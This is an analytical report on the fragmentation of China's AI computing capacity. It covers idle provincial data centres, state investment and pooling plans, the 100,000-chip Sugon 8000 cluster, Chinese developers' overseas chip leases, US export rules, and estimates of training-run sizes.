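Training across a few large sites is much more promising. A developer that controlled two or three centres, each with tens of thousands of similar chips, could connect them with dedicated fibre and use ordinary training methods with no loss of quality. Google's experience suggests the engineering is manageable, and the network would be cheap compared with the chips. Most of the capacity would then be usable, although a Chinese developer would still have to show that it can do this with far more than 1,000 chips.

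Purple Mountain Laboratories expects developers of general-purpose models to make the same choice. It says they want all their chips in one place but will accept up to three sites, preferably in the same city and with the same chips. They would rather move the servers than train across distant centres with different chips. The institute promotes pooling scattered chips, which makes its doubts about using them for the largest models more credible. It recommends pooled chips for companies that want to adapt an existing model, which might take a few dozen chips for three days.

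Small sites could also help with reinforcement learning. A site that generates attempts at problems needs a recent copy of the model but doesn't exchange gradients. For INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines in this way to improve a 32-billion-parameter model, according to Epoch AI. Generating attempts took four times as much computation as updating the model. A frontier model would need better links, since downloading a trillion two-byte parameters at 5 gigabits per second takes nearly an hour. But generating attempts is inference, so an H20 in a small, well-connected centre could contribute more than its rating of 0.15 H100e.

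## How China's clusters came to be scattered, and how large they are now

China's AI chips ended up in scattered data centres because speculators, local governments and many new model developers bought chips without knowing who would use them. Export controls encouraged hoarding and left owners with a mix of chip types, but much of the overbuilding would probably have happened without them. Beijing has since discouraged small projects and pushed for very large ones. By mid-2026 China had 52 sites with more than 10,000 AI chips each. In July Sugon completed a 100,000-chip system, which probably has the computing power of only 25,000 to 51,000 H100s.

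### The rush of 2023

Companies began announcing new data centres in March 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4, and within a month they were racing to stockpile chips, according to Sixth Tone's *Can China’s Unused Data Centers Get a Second Life?* At the height of the boom, from late 2023 to early 2024, they announced more than 500 projects.

Some of these buyers only wanted to rent out or resell the chips. Wallstreetcn's *The Hidden World of China's Computing Power* (2025) reports that many A100s, which had once cost nearly 100,000 yuan each, were still unopened in January 2025. Two months later, project managers were finding few buyers for their spare GPUs, according to TechSpot.

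The chips were also spread thinly because there were so many developers. Sixth Tone counts 144 companies that registered language models with regulators in 2024. Four large companies bought about 80% of that year's H20s, which by Caijing's count left 140,000 for everyone else. If the other 140 developers had bought all of those, they would have averaged about 1,000 each. When nine-tenths of the developers stopped training large models, the owners of many small clusters lost the customers they had counted on.

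### A data centre for every province

State money came later. Reuters reviewed government procurement documents and found that state investment in computing centres rose from 2.4 billion yuan in 2023 to 24.7 billion in 2024 (Malay Mail, 2025). Another 12.4 billion followed in the first half of 2025, most of it in Xinjiang, in the far west.

Local officials had several reasons to build that had little to do with training models:

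- They wanted economic growth and competed for projects with subsidies, cheap rent and tax breaks, according to The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn’t enough*.
- Tom's Hardware's *China's AI data center boom goes bust* adds that a property slump after 2020 increased the pressure to build.
- MIIT's *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure*, from the industry ministry, urged more AI capacity and set national targets for 2023 to 2025.
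- Investors expected government bodies and state-owned firms to rent the capacity, a project manager told Reuters.

According to The Star, an employee of a Chinese chip start-up told the South China Morning Post that provinces gave little thought to how a centre would operate once it was finished. Shan Zhiguang, a director at the State Information Centre, complained that they were following their suppliers' sales plans instead of market demand.

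The national "Eastern Data, Western Compute" programme, which steers data centres to eight hubs, gave local officials another reason to build. Shaanxi, which wasn't a hub, built 22 large data centres in the hope of becoming one.

Cheap western power is worth less to an AI data centre than it sounds. The Strategist gives prices for solar power as low as 0.19 yuan per kilowatt-hour in the west, against up to 0.43 in parts of the east. The eight chips in an H100 server draw 5.6 kilowatts at full load, so over a 720-hour month the most an owner could save is:

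5.6 × 720 × (0.43 − 0.19) ≈ 970 yuan

That is about 1% of the server's rent in autumn 2026, or perhaps 2% including cooling and the rest of the server. Owners who accepted a poor network or inexperienced staff to get cheap power probably lost more than they saved. The better argument for building in the west is that it has spare power, while the grids around Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen are under strain.

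The programme could have concentrated chips in a few very large western sites. Its planners meant the west to take work that can wait, which suits training, and such sites would have served that purpose well. Some do exist, and a map in *Are Data Centers the Solution to China's Renewables Excess Capacity?* (Ma, 2026) shows the largest data centre clusters in Inner Mongolia and Ningxia. Helen Fang of the bank HSBC told the South China Morning Post that the idle centres tended to be either far from the biggest cities or too small for mainstream customers. For training, being too small is the more serious problem.

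Local governments may have scattered less computing power than the publicity suggests. Reuters found 39.5 billion yuan of state investment. If all of it went to chips and none to buildings, it would buy at most 330,000 Ascend 910Bs at about 120,000 yuan each, or about 112,000 H100e. That is about 6% of the computing power in China in spring 2026. The documents behind the Reuters total may be incomplete, and they evidently leave out the telecom operators, since China Mobile alone planned to spend nearly twice as much on computing in 2024 as the Reuters total for that year.

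### Large clusters without users

China's state-owned telecom operators had a different problem. They built clusters of useful size, but with chips that few customers were ready for.

The government had tacitly ordered many state-backed projects to favour domestic chips, according to The Star. ChinaTalk cites Chinese articles that put the domestic share of China Mobile's 2024 computing infrastructure at 85%. An expert told TMTPost that Huawei and the operators had built clusters with tens of thousands of chips before users were ready to adopt them. One reason for the weak demand, according to a former manager at the AI company SenseTime, was that domestic GPUs worked only with certain models, so a company that wanted to use a foreign model had to find Nvidia chips.

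China Mobile's data centre in the north-eastern city of Harbin has 18,000 domestic chips. CAICT calls it the largest single AI cluster of any telecom operator in the world and gives its capacity as 6.93 EFLOPS. That is 385 trillion operations per second per chip, within the range of published 16-bit speeds for the Ascend 910B. At 16-bit precision, the cluster equals about 7,000 H100s.

Moving Harbin's chips to Shanghai wouldn't help a developer whose software doesn't run on them, so idle chips in a cluster like Harbin's aren't evidence of fragmentation.

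### Did export controls cause the scatter?

US export controls probably caused much of the hoarding, including the odd lots of chips that a leading technology company bought in 2023 at up to twice the official price. Speculators could profit only while buyers expected chips to stay scarce. But the United States imposed the first controls in October 2022, a month before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, so it's hard to tell how much of the hoarding came from fear of shortages and how much from excitement about AI.

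Local governments had reasons to build other than a chip shortage. State investment rose tenfold in 2024, when H100 rents in China halved and a buyer worried about scarcity would have had less reason to rush. Eastern Data, Western Compute also began in early 2022, before the American chip controls. When Xi Jinping rebuked local officials for overinvesting, he asked whether every province had to develop AI, computing power and new energy vehicles. Carmakers didn't depend on banned American chips as AI data centres did, so provinces evidently overbuild even without a shortage.

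The US and Chinese governments are both to blame for the mix of chip types in China's clusters. Washington kept changing which Nvidia chips China could buy, and Beijing favoured domestic ones. The large number of Chinese chipmakers adds to the problem. Gao Linli, a senior vice-president at the chipmaker Moore Threads, told China Daily that adapting software to each maker's tools is too great a burden on developers. She wants one set of code to run on all domestic hardware.

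Some mixing would have happened even with free trade, since growing companies rarely discard their older chips when they buy new ones. *Heterogeneity at Hyperscale* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a study of Alibaba's production clusters, attributes the industry's mixed fleets to the rapid growth of generative AI alongside continued use of older kinds of model.

Export controls made the scattering of China's chips more harmful, even where they didn't cause it. Without the controls, China would probably still have had too many small data centres, but with better chips. A few hundred H100s in a county town can't train a frontier model either, but a developer could run ordinary software on them, and the owner could easily sell them to someone with a larger cluster.

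### Beijing discourages small centres

The government first responded by making it harder to build data centres. In 2024 the National Development and Reform Commission stopped granting energy quotas for most new ones. It could make exceptions for those that used Huawei chips in one of the eight hubs, according to ChinaTalk. In early 2025 the commission began a nationwide assessment and tightened scrutiny of projects planned after 20 March. It also banned local governments from taking part in small computing projects. One person familiar with the matter told Reuters that new projects would need a signed customer and a minimum rate of use.

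The Strategist reports that Beijing wants every data centre to reach at least 60% utilisation and has ruled out new large centres in cities where existing ones are below 50%. These thresholds are less strict than they sound if they refer to filled racks.

Some local governments also changed their contracts. Dezhou, a city in Shandong, required the contractor for a 200-million-yuan centre to run it for at least five years and earn a minimum income from computing each year. These terms address the cause of the idle centres, because a builder who has to find customers is less likely to put chips where there is no demand for them.

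Cancellations suggest that the boom was ending before the ban. Local governments and companies cancelled more than 100 projects in the 18 months to mid-2025, compared with 11 in 2023, according to the Reuters report in Malay Mail. Many of those who cancelled must have doubted that they would make money, as the report suggests.

### A national network and a very large budget

Beijing plans to connect existing computing centres and aims to link public computing power nationwide in a standard way by 2028. In June 2025 Chen Yili, a deputy chief engineer at CAICT, described a national cloud service that would schedule work across public computing centres. Users would state how much computing they needed without having to know which chips would supply it.

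The network has grown fast, at least as a monitoring system. The national platform has connected to about 70% of the country's AI computing resources, according to Xinhua figures in Global Times. But at the end of 2025 it could assign work to only a small part of the capacity it monitored, and in August 2026 it was still in trial operation. HK01's *中國首個全國產10萬卡AI超集群投用 算力相當全人類計算200年* reports that researchers plan a direct optical link of about 1,000 km between Shenzhen and Guizhou, using fibre with four channels instead of one.

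The 2-trillion-yuan ($295 billion) data centre plan, which Bloomberg reported in June 2026, would go much further. China Mobile, China Telecom and other state firms would run most of the connected computing hubs, largely with domestic chips, according to The Standard's *China prepares US$295 billion plan to fund nationwide AI buildout*. The money would come mainly from government bonds and state investment funds, with help from banks and private investors. The plan was still in early discussions, and the government hadn't confirmed it (Avcioglu, 2026, *China preparing $295B plan to fund nationwide AI infrastructure push*).

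Such a plan could reduce fragmentation, because a few national operators can build larger sites than hundreds of local governments. It could also repeat the mistake of 2024, since those operators ran some of the least-used centres and would again have to rely largely on domestic chips. Customers are more likely to accept those chips now, because computing power is scarce and the software has had two more years to improve.

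The industry ministry published its own plan in September 2026. TechNode reports that it calls for 3.8 trillion yuan of investment in information infrastructure by 2030 (ServerNews gives 3.7 trillion) and for clusters of 10,000 and 100,000 or more chips. The plan also targets 9,800 EFLOPS of AI capacity by the end of 2030, which requires growth of about 40% a year from mid-2026, far slower than the growth the ministry reported for the year to June.

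Power policy may again influence where these clusters go. Ma argues that Beijing now wants data centres to absorb surplus wind and solar power in the west. That location is reasonable for training if each site is large and has a good network. Spreading new data centres across every wind farm with spare power would scatter compute again.

### Has pooling worked?

Pooling has worked on a modest scale for small customers. Nobody has publicly reported a frontier training run on pooled centres.

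Shanghai's platform, one of the two city platforms with the most detailed information, sells spare capacity from telecom operators, internet companies and other providers. By July 2025 it had connected more than 18 EFLOPS, some of it from as far away as Karamay in Xinjiang, according to CAICT. At 16-bit precision, that equals about 18,000 H100s. CAICT doesn't report how much of this capacity customers used.

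Wuxi, a city near Shanghai, reports less capacity but gives sales figures. Its platform combined 20 centres with a total of 3.56 EFLOPS, or about 3,600 H100e at 16-bit precision, an average of only 180 per centre. It had served 17 companies and sold 24 million yuan of computing. At autumn 2026 rents, that would pay for about 200 H100s for a year, or perhaps 360 H100e if the chips were cheap Ascends, so the sales amount to roughly 5–10% of one year's capacity. The centres may have had other customers who didn't use the platform, so this percentage doesn't measure how much they were used overall.

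Local governments have also asked cloud companies to rent their idle chips, and the industry ministry approved pilot schemes in several cities to reduce waste in small state-funded centres. These measures could well help small customers, but they do little to increase the size of the largest feasible training run.

### 52 large sites

China had 52 facilities with more than 10,000 AI chips each at the end of June 2026, according to TechNode, which cites a ministry figure. ServerNews interprets the same figure as the number built in a single year, which would make the total higher.

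These 52 sites have at least 10,000 chips each, so together they have at least 520,000, or about 13% of the roughly 4 million in the country. Their real share is probably larger, since 10,000 is only the minimum. If they averaged 40,000 chips each, they would have about half of the national total.

The computing power of a 10,000-chip site depends on which chips it uses. It would have 1,500 H100e with H20s, 3,400 with Ascend 910Bs and 10,000 with H100s. The minimum for all 52 sites is therefore between 78,000 and 520,000 H100e. The ministry's count also doesn't show how many of the sites could use all their chips for one job.

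Still, the figure suggests that not all of China's chips are in county data centres. CAICT's report mentions large clusters belonging to all the main kinds of owner, including China Telecom's pool of 10,000 domestic chips in Shanghai and a cluster of Baidu's own Kunlun P800 chips. China Telecom says a newer cluster in Guangdong should cut the time needed to train a trillion-parameter model from a year to about six months.

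### Sugon 8000

The largest Chinese cluster with public details is Sugon 8000 (also called Dawning 8000 or Dengfeng), in the central Chinese city of Zhengzhou. Nearly everything known about it comes from Sugon or state media.

Sugon built its 100,000-chip system in Zhengzhou in stages. The site had 60,000 chips in April 2026, according to ECNS's *China launches largest AI4S computing cluster with 60,000 chips* (2026). Sugon completed the full system on 10 July. Global Times reports that the chips, network and storage are all domestic, and that the system fits into 2,000 square metres because liquid cooling lets the chips sit close together. Work has begun on a second domestic system of the same size.

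Sugon hasn't published the full specifications, as Xataka's *China acaba de reunir 100.000 aceleradores nacionales en un superclúster* points out. The best clue to its speed is a comparison by Bu Jingde, an engineer at a national computing research centre, who told state television that one second of its peak output would take all of humanity 200 years. These comparisons usually assume one calculation per person per second:

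8 billion people × 200 years × 31.6 million seconds per year ≈ 5 × 10¹⁹ operations

That is about 50 EFLOPS, or 500 trillion operations per second per chip. Sugon 8000 is equivalent to about 51,000 H100s if Bu meant 16-bit operations, or about 25,000 if he meant 8-bit ones.

Li Bin, the system's chief designer, told Global Times that the system could meet 5–10% of China's demand for tokens if it ran only inference. That claim allows a rough check, because ChinaTalk estimated in April that Chinese inference took 237,000 H100e running continuously, and 5–10% of that is 12,000 to 24,000 H100e. Demand had grown by July, and no system runs at its peak all the time, so the two claims are compatible. Neither is exact enough to show which precision Bu meant.

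It's also unclear how well the chips work as one machine. In July Sugon said more than 70 applications had run on 10,000 chips, but it described no job that used all 100,000. *China unveils first 100,000-card AI supercluster hardware, showcases 10 frontier research applications* (Wang and Ma, 2026) reports that more than 20 applications were running on the full system by October. In November ITHome still described the Zhengzhou network as serving three clusters with 30,000 chips in all, though that figure probably dates from earlier in the year. Sugon says the same network can connect up to 114,000 chips.

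The uses that Sugon has publicised are mostly scientific. WAM's *China unveils top 10 applications of homegrown AI supercluster* (2026) names a digital model of the human brain, a simulation of the universe and a global weather forecast. For one simulation, of the exhaust from 33 rocket nozzles, ITHome's *曙光 8000 支撑可重复使用火箭研发* gives two measures of efficiency:

- Weak scaling was 99%. This means that when researchers enlarged the problem in step with the number of chips, almost nothing was lost.
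- Strong scaling was 73%. Here the problem stays the same size while the number of chips grows, and the speed-up was 73% of the ideal.

The second measure is closer to training with a fixed amount of text per step. But these results are weak evidence of how well the system would train a language model. In a fluid simulation, each chip mainly swaps data with the chips that handle neighbouring regions, while in training every copy of the model has to combine its gradients with all the others. ITHome also doesn't give the number of chips at which the comparison began.

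Sugon 8000 is the size of a frontier training cluster, at least by 2024 standards. If it does have 50 EFLOPS at 16-bit precision and could train at 30% of its peak, a run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations would take about 380 days, not counting time lost to failures. At the lower estimate of its speed, the run would take just over two years. A developer would need the whole system for that time, but its operators are running it as a shared national facility, and Sugon is offering it to universities, research institutes and companies in more than 30 fields.

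### Clusters on paper

A second 100,000-chip cluster is planned. In September 2026 Moore Threads said it would build one with JD Cloud, the cloud business of the online retailer JD, to train and run models. Global Times' *Chinese firms plan to build 100,000-GPU AI cluster* (2026) reports the company's statement but gives neither the chip model nor a completion date. Without the chip model, the cluster's planned capacity cannot be converted to H100e.

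An older plan in the far west would have provided more computing power. Bloomberg found documents for 39 data centres, mostly in Xinjiang and neighbouring Qinghai, whose builders wanted more than 115,000 Nvidia H100s and H200s. About 80,500 of these were for one state-owned centre in Yiwu County, according to 3DTested's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs*. Another developer, Nyocor, planned to install about 5,000 H100s in stages, starting with 2,000.

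Nobody has shown that the chips arrived. Construction was under way at the time of Bloomberg's report, but people familiar with US investigations doubted that any smuggling network could supply so many chips. Two senior Biden administration officials estimated that all of China had about 25,000 restricted chips. That now looks far too low, because later smuggling estimates are many times higher.

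The cost is another reason for doubt. At Epoch AI's 2024 price of about $28,000 per H100, the chips for Yiwu would cost about 16 billion yuan, excluding any smuggler's markup and the rest of each server. That is more than the total state investment in computing centres that Reuters found nationwide for the first half of 2025. Yiwu's builders could have found private money or bought the chips later, but the project shouldn't count towards China's computing power without evidence of a purchase.

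### How far behind the largest American sites

The table puts these clusters next to xAI's in Memphis, which set the benchmark in 2024.

| Cluster | Chips | H100e | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| China Mobile, Harbin | 18,000 domestic | about 7,000 | Running |
| Sugon 8000, Zhengzhou | 100,000 domestic | 25,000 to 51,000 | Running since July 2026 |
| JD Cloud and Moore Threads | 100,000 domestic | Unknown | Planned |
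| Yiwu County, Xinjiang | 80,500 H100s and H200s | 80,500 | No evidence of the chips |
| xAI, Memphis | 100,000 H100s | 100,000 | Running since 2024 |

American sites have grown a lot since 2024. McGuire's H200 comparison implies that the largest one running in December 2025 had a little over 250,000 H100e. Sugon 8000 has between a tenth and a fifth of that. The gap will be hard to close with current budgets. Ma cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that the top American cloud companies spend about eight times as much on AI infrastructure as the four largest Chinese firms. Ma suggests that Chinese companies may spend less partly because they also rely on state-backed data centres.

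The largest known clusters, however, are about the same size relative to each country's stock of chips. An American site with 250,000 H100e had about 1.7% of the 15 million or more that the United States controlled at the end of 2025. Sugon 8000 has between 1.4% and 2.8% of the 1.8 million in China. China's largest known cluster is therefore smaller mainly because the country has fewer and weaker chips overall. To match the American site, China would have to put about 14% of its computing power in one place, a far higher concentration than in the United States.

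This comparison depends on which Chinese clusters are public. CAICT says Alibaba designed its Lingjun system to expand to 100,000 GPUs, but doesn't say how many Alibaba has installed. If Alibaba or ByteDance has an undisclosed cluster larger than Sugon's, China's chips are already more concentrated than America's.

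## What Chinese AI developers train on, rent and say they lack

China's richest AI developers rent thousands of Nvidia chips abroad. ByteDance was already doing so when many data centres at home stood idle, so the idle capacity was evidently a poor substitute. The Chinese training clusters with published sizes are small by American standards. DeepSeek used 2,048 chips for its V3 model in 2024, and Moonshot, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, had about 20,000 for its 2026 flagship. Because rival companies divide the country's good chips among them, training runs would be limited even if every data centre were well run.

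### Who rents what

Most of what we know about these leases comes from unnamed sources in four news organisations.

| Developer | Provider and place | Chips | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | Aolani, Malaysia | about 36,000 B200s | First payments reportedly made |
| ByteDance | Nscale, Norway | over 2,000 B200s | In use |
| ByteDance | Indonesia | over 7,000 B200s | Under consideration |
| Tencent | Oracle, South-East Asia | about 100,000, type unknown | Reportedly cancelled |
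| Tencent | Nscale, Indonesia | about 6,000 GB300s | Due in early 2027 |
| Moonshot | Europe | 8,000 or more Blackwells | Talks, no known deal |

The Wall Street Journal first reported ByteDance's Malaysian cluster, which Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator* describes as 500 Nvidia racks worth about $2.5 billion. The 36,000 chips are from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200. At two and a half H100s per chip, the cluster would have about 90,000 H100e, more than any cluster in China with public details.

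The Norwegian lease is better documented. Nscale, a Nvidia-backed British company, disclosed it while preparing to list its shares in the United States. Morales (2026), in *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips*, identifies the customer as a Singaporean subsidiary of ByteDance that provided 73% of Nscale's revenue in 2025.

Tencent's lease from Oracle was the largest. On 30 September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Tencent had agreed to pay about $7 billion over five years, with about 30% upfront, according to Reuters' *China's Tencent leases 100,000 chips from US tech firm Oracle* (2026). The newspaper later reported that Oracle had cancelled the contract after American officials raised concerns. Reuters could not immediately verify the report (*Oracle abandons $7 billion Tencent AI deal under Trump's pressure*).

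Neither company named the chips, but the price gives a clue:

$7 billion ÷ (100,000 chips × 5 years × 8,760 hours) ≈ $1.60 per chip-hour

Tom's Hardware's *Tencent scores 100,000 offshore AI chip deal with Oracle for $7 billion* compares this price with about $2.80 for an H100 on a one-year contract. It puts the cost of servers with 100,000 Blackwell B200s at $5.44 billion, which would have left Oracle little of the $7 billion for buildings, power and profit. Chips of the H100's generation are therefore more likely, and the lease probably provided about 100,000 H100e, compared with 250,000 if the chips had been Blackwells.

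The lease would not necessarily have given Tencent a single cluster of 100,000 chips, because Oracle planned to spread them over several data centres. An Lin of Alibaba Cloud would call that a fake cluster. Tencent was apparently still willing to pay $7 billion (about 47 billion yuan at November's exchange rate) for the lease. That is more than all the state investment in computing centres that Reuters found in China between 2023 and mid-2025, though the rent also covers five years of operation.

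Tencent's other deals are smaller. According to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia-backed Nscale struck secret $3 billion deals with Chinese companies Tencent, ByteDance*, the Financial Times reported on 1 December Tencent's lease of GB300s, also Blackwell chips, in Indonesia. Tencent had previously signed a deal worth over $1.2 billion for Blackwells in Japan and Australia.

Alibaba's computing capacity is harder to estimate. The Financial Times names Alibaba and ByteDance as the biggest clients of South-East Asian data centres, and Alibaba has also held talks with Nscale, but neither report gives the number of chips.

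Without Oracle and Moonshot, the leases in the table total about 51,000 Blackwells, or 128,000 H100e. That is a small part of the roughly one million H100e that ChinaTalk thinks Chinese companies rent abroad. In *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, King (2026) derives a lower bound of 670,000 from a wider set of press reports.

### Training or inference?

Some overseas leases don't replace capacity a company would prefer at home, because a company with users abroad would rent some chips near them even if Chinese data centres were excellent. ByteDance earns about a quarter of its revenue outside China and has AI teams in Singapore, San Jose and Seattle. It wants the Malaysian cluster for research outside China and to meet growing customer demand worldwide, according to The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia*.

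Moonshot also seems to have wanted chips in Europe mostly for inference. Two of the four people CNBC spoke to about its talks with European cloud companies said it mainly wanted to serve users, and one knew of interest in training as well, according to UA.News' *Moonshot AI sought access to Nvidia Blackwell chips in Europe*. In July the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had accused Moonshot of using servers with GB300s in Thailand, probably for training. Infobae's *El laboratorio chino Moonshot buscó alquilar en Europa chips de Nvidia vetados* (2026) reports that Moonshot did not comment.

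Chinese companies use South-East Asian capacity especially for training, according to Tom's Hardware's summary of a Financial Times report. Huawei trained Pangu Ultra on its Ascend chips, so the report's claim that domestic chips can't yet do training is too strong. But ByteDance and Tencent probably see it that way, because moving a training run to Ascends means rewriting software and accepting slower chips.

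ByteDance was renting compute abroad even after H100 rents in China had roughly halved during 2024. In January 2025 Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis called the company a top customer of Oracle and Google in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, and a month later ByteDance began renting H100s from Aolani in Malaysia. Price was not a good reason to leave China, but the H100s there had arrived despite American export controls, and a company with a large business abroad had good reason to avoid them.

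ByteDance rents the Norwegian site even though it has only about 2,000 chips and is thousands of kilometres from most of ByteDance's users. Size and distance alone therefore can't explain why a Chinese county data centre of similar size lacks customers. The difference must lie largely in the chips, the network, the operator or the law, and the chips are the most obvious explanation. This fits a shortage of good chips better than it fits fragmentation.

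### Nvidia's 51% rule and Washington's licences

The Financial Times reported in early November 2026 that Nvidia has told cloud companies to provide at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese customers. The newspaper's five sources said the rule covers only future contracts, according to Yeni Şafak's *Nvidia orders partners to cut China exposure*. Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied it.

TechRadar's *Nvidia reportedly tells data center customers to trim exposure* says Nvidia introduced the rule over the summer and passed it on verbally. TechRadar describes the quota as a share of revenue, while others describe it as a share of services. The two measures would differ for a provider that charges Chinese customers more, and one of CNBC's sources said an upfront payment from Moonshot had been proposed at 30–50% above what others pay.

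A provider can meet the quota by finding other customers, so the rule doesn't necessarily reduce what Chinese companies rent. Aolani has signed letters of intent that would bring its planned capacity in Malaysia to as much as 580 megawatts by 2027, according to Xinhua's *Singapore firm plans for up to 500MW AI data center capacity* (2026). Tencent's 6,000 chips in Indonesia take up nearly half of a 24-megawatt site, as Boursorama's *Nscale sous surveillance pour ses contrats avec Tencent et ByteDance* reports, which is about 2 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, Aolani would have room for 290,000 chips and could rent 142,000 of them to Chinese companies. (The same rate gives 72 megawatts for ByteDance's 36,000 chips, close to the 80 that Aolani had committed to for 2026.)

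But Aolani would also have to find customers for the other 148,000. One Singapore-based group told the Financial Times that it was "difficult to find enough non-Chinese clients outside the US", according to Tom's Hardware.

Washington's rule of 19 November is a much bigger obstacle. It requires a licence for more than about 750 H100s. Every lease in the table exceeds that limit, and ByteDance's Malaysian cluster is 120 times over it. Operators can't avoid the rule by splitting a customer's work between small sites, because it counts the combined capacity of linked data centres, according to National Law Review. The rule also covers chips already in place. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) says providers above the limit have 90 days from the rule's effective date to get a licence if they want to continue.

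According to The Vanguard USA, Washington exempted commercial recommender systems, so ByteDance could still use foreign chips to choose videos for TikTok users. Large language models are not exempt. If Washington refuses most licences, Chinese developers will have to train in China or on chips that the rule doesn't cover, and their choices will show how much of the domestic capacity they can use.

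### The training runs we know about

DeepSeek's V3 is the Chinese run with the clearest published figures. DeepSeek trained it in 2024 on 2,048 H800s, using 2.788 million chip-hours:

2,788,000 ÷ 2,048 ÷ 24 ≈ 57 days

An H800 calculates as fast as an H100. At 30–40% of peak 16-bit speed, the run took 3 to 4 × 10²⁴ operations, about a tenth of what Meta used for Llama 3 405B.

DeepSeek probably stopped training its model at 57 days because of its budget, the other work its chips had to do, or the belief that the model was good enough. China had enough H800s for a larger training run, since Chinese buyers had got about 116,000 of these chips and DeepSeek used less than 2% of them. Cluster size wasn't a hard limit either, because DeepSeek could have tripled the computation by running the same chips for six months.

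The true figure may be higher, as ChinaTalk suspects, because developers have reasons to underreport it. A low figure makes them look efficient and draws less attention from American export officials. Even if the true figure were 50% higher, V3 would still be a small training run.

According to The Decoder, The Information reported in late 2025 that DeepSeek was training on thousands of smuggled Nvidia Blackwell chips. A cluster of 4,000 would have nearly five times the computing power of the one DeepSeek used to train V3.

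Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, rivalled the leading American models on important benchmarks. Bloomberg reported that Moonshot leases about 20,000 Nvidia chips from Alibaba, one of its main investors, to train and run its models. Bloomberg's sources said the chips were H200s, but Alibaba called that "completely groundless", according to Asianet Newsable's *BABA Stock At Near Two-Month Highs*. Alibaba did not deny supplying 20,000 Nvidia chips of some kind. If they are H20s, the cluster is equivalent to only 3,000 H100s.

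The table shows how many operations several clusters could complete in 100 days at 40% of their 16-bit peak. An actual run may use far fewer.

| Cluster | H100e | Operations in 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's for V3, 2024 | 2,048 | 7 × 10²⁴ |
| Meta's for Llama 3 405B, 2024 | 16,384 | 6 × 10²⁵ |
| Moonshot's from Alibaba, 2026 | 3,000 to 20,000 | 1 to 7 × 10²⁵ |
| ByteDance's in Malaysia, planned | 90,000 | 3 × 10²⁶ |
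| Largest American site, December 2025 | 250,000 | 9 × 10²⁶ |

Moonshot's cluster is at most slightly larger than the one Meta used two years earlier, and less than a tenth the size of the largest American site. Moonshot may have added the Thai servers, and it also needed some of the Alibaba chips to serve users.

K3's good results don't prove that it had a large training run. DIGITIMES's *Kimi K3 surge traces to Moonshot AI's GTC roadmap* (2026) attributes the results to months of work on the model's architecture and training methods, which chief executive Yang Zhilin had described in March. Kratsios offered another explanation, saying he had information that Moonshot had used Fable, a model from the American company Anthropic, to develop K3. Learning from another company's model can save a developer a lot of computation.

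K3 was probably limited by the number of chips Moonshot could get rather than by the size of the cluster, if it was limited at all. ByteDance has run a job on 12,288 Nvidia chips with little loss of efficiency, so 20,000 is well within reach of good engineers. Alibaba had far more than 20,000 chips, as one of four companies that bought an average of at least 140,000 H20s each in 2024. Moonshot's cluster was as large as its provider would lease or as Moonshot could afford, and better networks in county data centres wouldn't have changed that.

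### What developers complain about

Chinese developers were already short of computing capacity in June 2024, during the glut. The Information reported that the video platform Kuaishou had limited the number of people testing Kling, its video model, to avoid running out of capacity. *China's AI companies are reportedly rationing the use of their services* (Lim, 2024) adds that Moonshot was warning users about peak hours and that Alibaba, Baidu and ByteDance were making heavy corporate users wait. ByteDance dismissed this as "market rumors".

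In the same half-year, customers used only about a third of the chip time in the AI computing centres that TMTPost counted. If the developers could have used the idle chips, they had strong reason to rent them. Some of the idle time was at night, when it couldn't help meet peak-hour demand, but a company that turns away customers can afford to rent extra chips for the whole day. The other idle chips must have been unsuitable or hard to find.

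By the summer of 2026 the shortage was widespread. Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions in July because K3's users were straining its capacity. On a call in August, Tencent's chief strategy officer, James Mitchell, said that the price of renting computing power was still rising. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that the company could sell its existing orders at "more than 30% profit" over what it had paid a few months earlier.

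Nearly all of these complaints are about serving customers, and none is about a training run that failed because the cluster was too small. But serving and training use the same chips, so when Moonshot had to choose between new subscribers and existing ones, it had little compute to spare to train its next model.

A developer's statements about shortages need some discounting, because each audience gives it a reason to say something different:

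- Alibaba blamed export controls in November 2023 when it abandoned the spin-off of its cloud business, saying they "may materially and adversely affect" its ability to serve customers. A public company has to warn investors of such risks, and the controls were also a convenient explanation for a failed plan.
- Lau was talking to shareholders, who would like to hear that expensive orders have risen in value.
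- Officials from Guangdong, Tencent's home province, visited the company to ask it to support domestic chips, according to the report on the cancelled Oracle lease. An executive who has had such a visit is unlikely to complain in public about Huawei's software.

Actions that cost companies money are more believable than their statements. Moonshot gave up subscription revenue in the month it launched its flagship, and Tencent agreed to pay about $2 billion upfront for chips in other companies' data centres. Neither decision would make sense if the company could get what it needed from an idle data centre in China.

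None of these companies blames scattered clusters, but that isn't strong evidence against fragmentation, because a developer sees only the chips it can buy. If a local government keeps 2,000 good chips idle, the developer just notices that chips are scarce.

### How concentrated are the chips?

ByteDance is probably the largest user of AI chips in China. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) estimates that it occupies about a fifth of the country's data centre capacity and rents nearly all of it from other companies. Capacity here is measured in power, and much of ByteDance's share must run ordinary servers for its video apps. If ByteDance also had a fifth of the AI chips in China, it would have about 360,000 H100 equivalents.

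We can only roughly estimate the range of computing power that the four big internet companies hold together. They took about 80% of H20s in 2024. If they hold the same share of all legally imported chips and no Chinese-made or smuggled ones, they have about 370,000 H100e, a fifth of the computing power in China. If they also hold half of the Chinese-made and smuggled chips, they have about a million H100e, or nearly three-fifths. The lower figure is certainly too low, because ByteDance and others have bought Chinese-made chips.

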